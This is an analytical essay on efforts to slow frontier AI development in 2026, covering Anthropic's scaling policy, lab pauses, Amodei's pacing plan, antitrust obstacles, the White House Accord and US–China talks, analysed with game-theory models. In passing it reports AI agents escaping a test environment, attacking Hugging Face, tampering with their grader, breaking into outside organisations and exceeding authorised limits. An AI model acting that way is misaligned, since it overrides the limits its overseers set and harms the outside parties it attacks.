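Since 2023 Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks. The original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, was that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind the models' abilities. The pledge did not depend on rivals making the same promise, but it had exceptions. The 2023 version allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless actor. From October 2024 the policy said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. One executive, quoted by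 Semafor, explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards but turned some future ones, such as a demanding standard of protection against theft, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and the company no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead.

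Armstrong and colleagues' race model predicts this kind of condition, because in the model a leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. The executive's explanation also fits an assurance game, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma could give the same explanation and would keep racing even if its rivals slowed down. The February decision doesn't show which game the company was in, because no rival had offered to slow down.

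The decision shows why the pledge was a poor commitment. Anthropic could rewrite the policy when keeping it became burdensome, so rivals had little reason to rely on it. A pause by one company might still have had some effect. In Gan's scenario, one laboratory of three that slows down alone achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would, but it gives up its own chance of the prize.

### A letter asking for the means to slow down

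On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 people signed. Willison lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but made no commitments of their own. The blogger thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they asked for preparations, not an immediate slowdown.

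They argued that no company or country can slow development alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Anthropic had made a similar case in June, in *When AI builds itself*. The journalists Olson and Schechner quote its warning that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that a developer who continued while others paused could take the lead.

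The request does not fit a one-round prisoner's dilemma well, despite the label in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Better monitoring would change nothing in a one-round dilemma, but it helps in an assurance game or in a repeated game such as Fudenberg and Koh's. If the signatories were sincere, they believed they were in one of these games. However, signing required little of the companies, and asking the government to act left each of them free to continue.

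### Pauses nobody had promised

Earlier in July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents had escaped from the closed environment where the company was testing them. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that hundreds of them attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and that agents tried to tamper with the system grading them. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards models for successful results) for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

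Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reported that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused again after an agent got around its internet restrictions. The Press Trust of India reported that this pause covered all other training, evaluation and tool use by the company's most capable models.

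Neither company made its pause conditional on a rival's. In the simple prisoner's dilemma, a laboratory always loses by slowing down alone, but that game leaves out losses that fall only on the careless laboratory. In the first example with two laboratories, rushing earns a laboratory 5 against a careful rival and 1 against a fast one, while care earns 3 and 0. If rushing also carries a 10 per cent chance of an incident that would cost the laboratory 25 in damages and lost customers, it is worth 2.5 and −1.5 on average, so care is better whatever the rival does. If engineers cut the chance of an incident to 2 per cent, rushing is worth 4.5 and 0.5, and the laboratory goes back to rushing.

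This would explain why the summer pauses were short and why both companies, which had private reasons to worry, paused after break-ins by their own agents. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes an investigation of several AI companies by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition. If agents attack the system that grades them, their developer may also be training them to cheat, which makes the product worse.

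Fear of a shared disaster could also lead a developer to pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high enough hazard can make a leader slow down alone. A pause by a developer that had suffered no break-in, or one that continued long after the repairs, would be better evidence of that fear. The break-ins raised both the companies' legal exposure and their estimates of the danger, so the pauses alone are not enough to tell which mattered more.

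### Amodei's plan and his rivals' replies

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development throughout the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned agents like those in the Hugging Face attack could take over the entire internet. He proposes that each leading company give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, and Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for others. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and democratic governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. He acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support.

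The replies were warm but short on specifics. Sam Altman agreed with the call for pacing and promised evaluators at OpenAI too. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the supporters. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

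Musk's version, in which companies would delay releases while research continued at full speed, could make pacing harder. The danger inside the laboratories would keep growing, and each company would know less about its rivals' progress, which makes restraint harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators as the remedy for hidden progress, but their model also requires the rival to receive the information. Amodei's evaluators would verify safety practices and report incidents. If they could not tell other companies how fast a developer was advancing, they would make that developer safer, but its rivals would not see the restraint they have to respond to.

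Evaluators' access is a further problem. Amodei reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. But thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories have not given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who sees only what a company chooses to show cannot rule out a secret training run.

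Sixteen days after the first essay, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI had not made the decision conditional on what its rivals did, and outsiders could not check the tests. Giving up a release is stronger evidence than an essay because it costs sales. But OpenAI was already selling the earlier GPT-6 Astra, and a product that exceeded its authority could have brought lawsuits and driven away business customers. As in Tsoy's model of the supply chain, a company that bears the cost of failures has its own reason to prevent them.

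### Danger, protection or publicity

Nobody outside the companies can observe their leaders' motives for calling for restraint. The leaders may fear a disaster that would ruin everyone, want rules that keep newcomers out, or be advertising. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a possible sale of shares. A warning that a company's products are almost too powerful could attract investors as well as alarm them.

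The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, takes the second view. He said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption from competition law were seeking barriers to entry, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules.

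Regulation can protect large companies. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a developer with revenue of $20 billion, but 20 per cent for one with $100 million. Rules that applied only to the most capable models would remove most of this disadvantage for smaller developers, and Amodei's proposals are aimed at frontier companies. A limit on the leaders' speed could help smaller rivals catch up, but it would preserve the leaders' advantage if it also bound those rivals.

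If protection fully explained support for pacing, companies behind the leaders should oppose it. Gomez did and Zuckerberg saw no need for it, but Musk and Hassabis, whose companies Alberto places behind Anthropic and OpenAI, supported it. Their support doesn't show that they are afraid, since a company that is behind gains when the leaders slow down. Statements are consistent with too many motives to settle the question. The pauses are better evidence that the companies took the danger seriously, although they may have been concerned mainly about danger to themselves.

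### Competition law as an obstacle

AI companies might break the law by agreeing to slow down, even if they all wanted to. Holland & Knight explains that courts could treat such an agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, can prohibit such deals, and existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection. Amodei therefore asked for a narrow waiver. Law360 reports that AI companies sought a broad exemption and the Trump administration called this "moat-digging".

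Four subscribers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, they argue that the agreement would reduce the value of their subscriptions. They accept that development needs to slow for safety, but object to private companies arranging it among themselves.

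OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, and several competition experts agreed that existing law leaves room for cooperation against catastrophic risks. Their view applies more clearly to safety research and warnings about cyberattacks than to a common limit on speed, which accounts for most of the effect in Gan's model.

Legal risk can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. In the original assurance game, two careful laboratories earn 3 each, and one that rushes while its rival takes care earns 2. Suppose the laboratories can be careful together only through an agreement that exposes each to expected legal damages of 1.5. Mutual care then earns them 1.5 each, while rushing alone still earns 2, so rushing is now better whatever the rival does. A legal waiver would restore the assurance game without forcing either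 laboratory to slow down.

Companies might avoid some of this risk by pacing without an agreement. Each could publish its own limits, watch its rivals and speed up if they sped up. The same strategy sustains restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. US law generally requires evidence of an agreement and allows companies to make similar choices independently. But plaintiffs could present public promises and shared evaluators as signs of a hidden deal, and the subscribers' lawsuit already traces the alleged coordination to the July letter.

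### The White House Accord and binding rules

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a one-page voluntary agreement with four layers of protection: internal controls on models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. Baker Botts points out that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it morally binding.

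At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors could therefore start work a month before the standards are ready. The board committees "will aim to" meet by the end of January, which is weaker than a promise.

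An auditor chosen and paid by the company it inspects has a conflict of interest. Suppose it earns 1 unit of income a year from a client and expects to keep the contract for five years. If reporting a serious fault creates a 60 per cent chance of losing the client, the report costs the auditor 3 units on average. If silence creates a 10 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it 20 units, silence costs 2 on average. The auditor therefore earns more by keeping quiet, much as regulators in Alalawi and colleagues' trust game earn more by not enforcing. If the government assigned the auditor and the company could not dismiss it, an honest report would cost the auditor nothing.

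Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors and, in her headline, calls the problem a giant loophole. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she might profit if auditors had to be accredited, but that doesn't make the conflict of interest she points out any less real.

The accord sets no limit on speed, so it does not slow the race in Gan's model. A company that broke its promises would risk its reputation and the administration's goodwill. It might also be charged with deceiving consumers, which the FTC is already investigating at AI companies.

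Binding laws are stronger, but not as strong as they look. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission demand information about general-purpose models, test them, and order companies to restrict or withdraw them. The Commission can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

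For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the largest EU fine would be €900 million. If the payoffs in the first prisoner's dilemma are in billions of euros, a laboratory gains €2 billion by rushing against a careful rival, so the fine would not stop it, though losing access to the European market might. But neither law prohibits speed, so a company that meets its safety and reporting duties can still race.

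Companies can also meet a law's requirements without changing the policies they actually follow. Thezvi claims that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its own policy as the real one. Amodei's November essay goes further than either law, proposing legislated speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He would also keep companies liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they complied with the new rules.

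The US government imposed some of the year's strongest restraints using powers it already had. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found it had similar capabilities. Unlike the accord, these decisions took products off the market or delayed them. They also relied on officials' judgement of particular models, so companies can be less certain about what their rivals will have to do.

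### The United States and China

After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which agree on these points, except that the American text uses the term "super intelligence". Neither text limits AI development or provides for inspections. The theory of verified agreements therefore applies mainly to what the two governments might do later.

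The incident channel addresses a smaller problem, which is that if American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company by accident, China might take it for an attack. Suppose China sees a 20 per cent chance that the break-in was deliberate, and the United States sends technical logs. If an innocent government could produce convincing logs 90 per cent of the time and a guilty one only 10 per cent, the logs would reduce China's estimate to just under 3 per cent. If a guilty government could fake them just as often, the estimate would stay at 20 per cent. The channel is therefore most useful if the two sides agree beforehand on what counts as an incident and what evidence they will share. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, commentators were still asking before the November summit how the text would define an incident and who would staff the channel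 on each side.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. In the Chinese account carried by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain under human control, a broader aim that commits neither side to anything specific. Compliance with an oral understanding about secret military systems is almost impossible to verify, and a side that broke it would face consequences only if it were caught.

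Three days before the meeting, the United States had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Amodei also wants to keep export controls while seeking an understanding with China. A lead gives American companies more room to be careful, but Chinese state media described his plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. This response fits an assurance game in which each side doubts the other's restraint. It also fits Stafford and colleagues' model, in which a hostile state that is falling behind may gamble on a technology it doesn't fully understand.

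### Who gained the power to decide

The companies still decide how fast to develop AI. Evaluators gained access to laboratories, but Amodei's plan lets them verify and report without giving them a veto. Under the accord, auditors' reports go to independent board committees that are supposed to enforce repairs. This could shift some power from chief executives to directors, though directors answer mainly to shareholders. Employees gained influence by making their worries public, but only the few people who run the companies can order a pause.

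The US executive gained more influence over AI than any other part of government. Officials delayed models through export controls, set dates for the accord and formed a task force to consider how existing liability law applies to AI companies. Congress had no part in the accord, and the administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation. A president can also change course quickly. In September, Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax, and rivals deciding whether to rely on American restraint have to allow for him changing his mind in either direction.

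Elected legislators and governments adopted Europe's AI Act, which gives the public an indirect say in how the Commission uses its powers. American voters have no comparable federal law for advanced models. The four subscribers challenged the companies directly in court, but the court can decide only whether the companies unlawfully restrained competition, and it cannot set the pace of AI development on the public's behalf.
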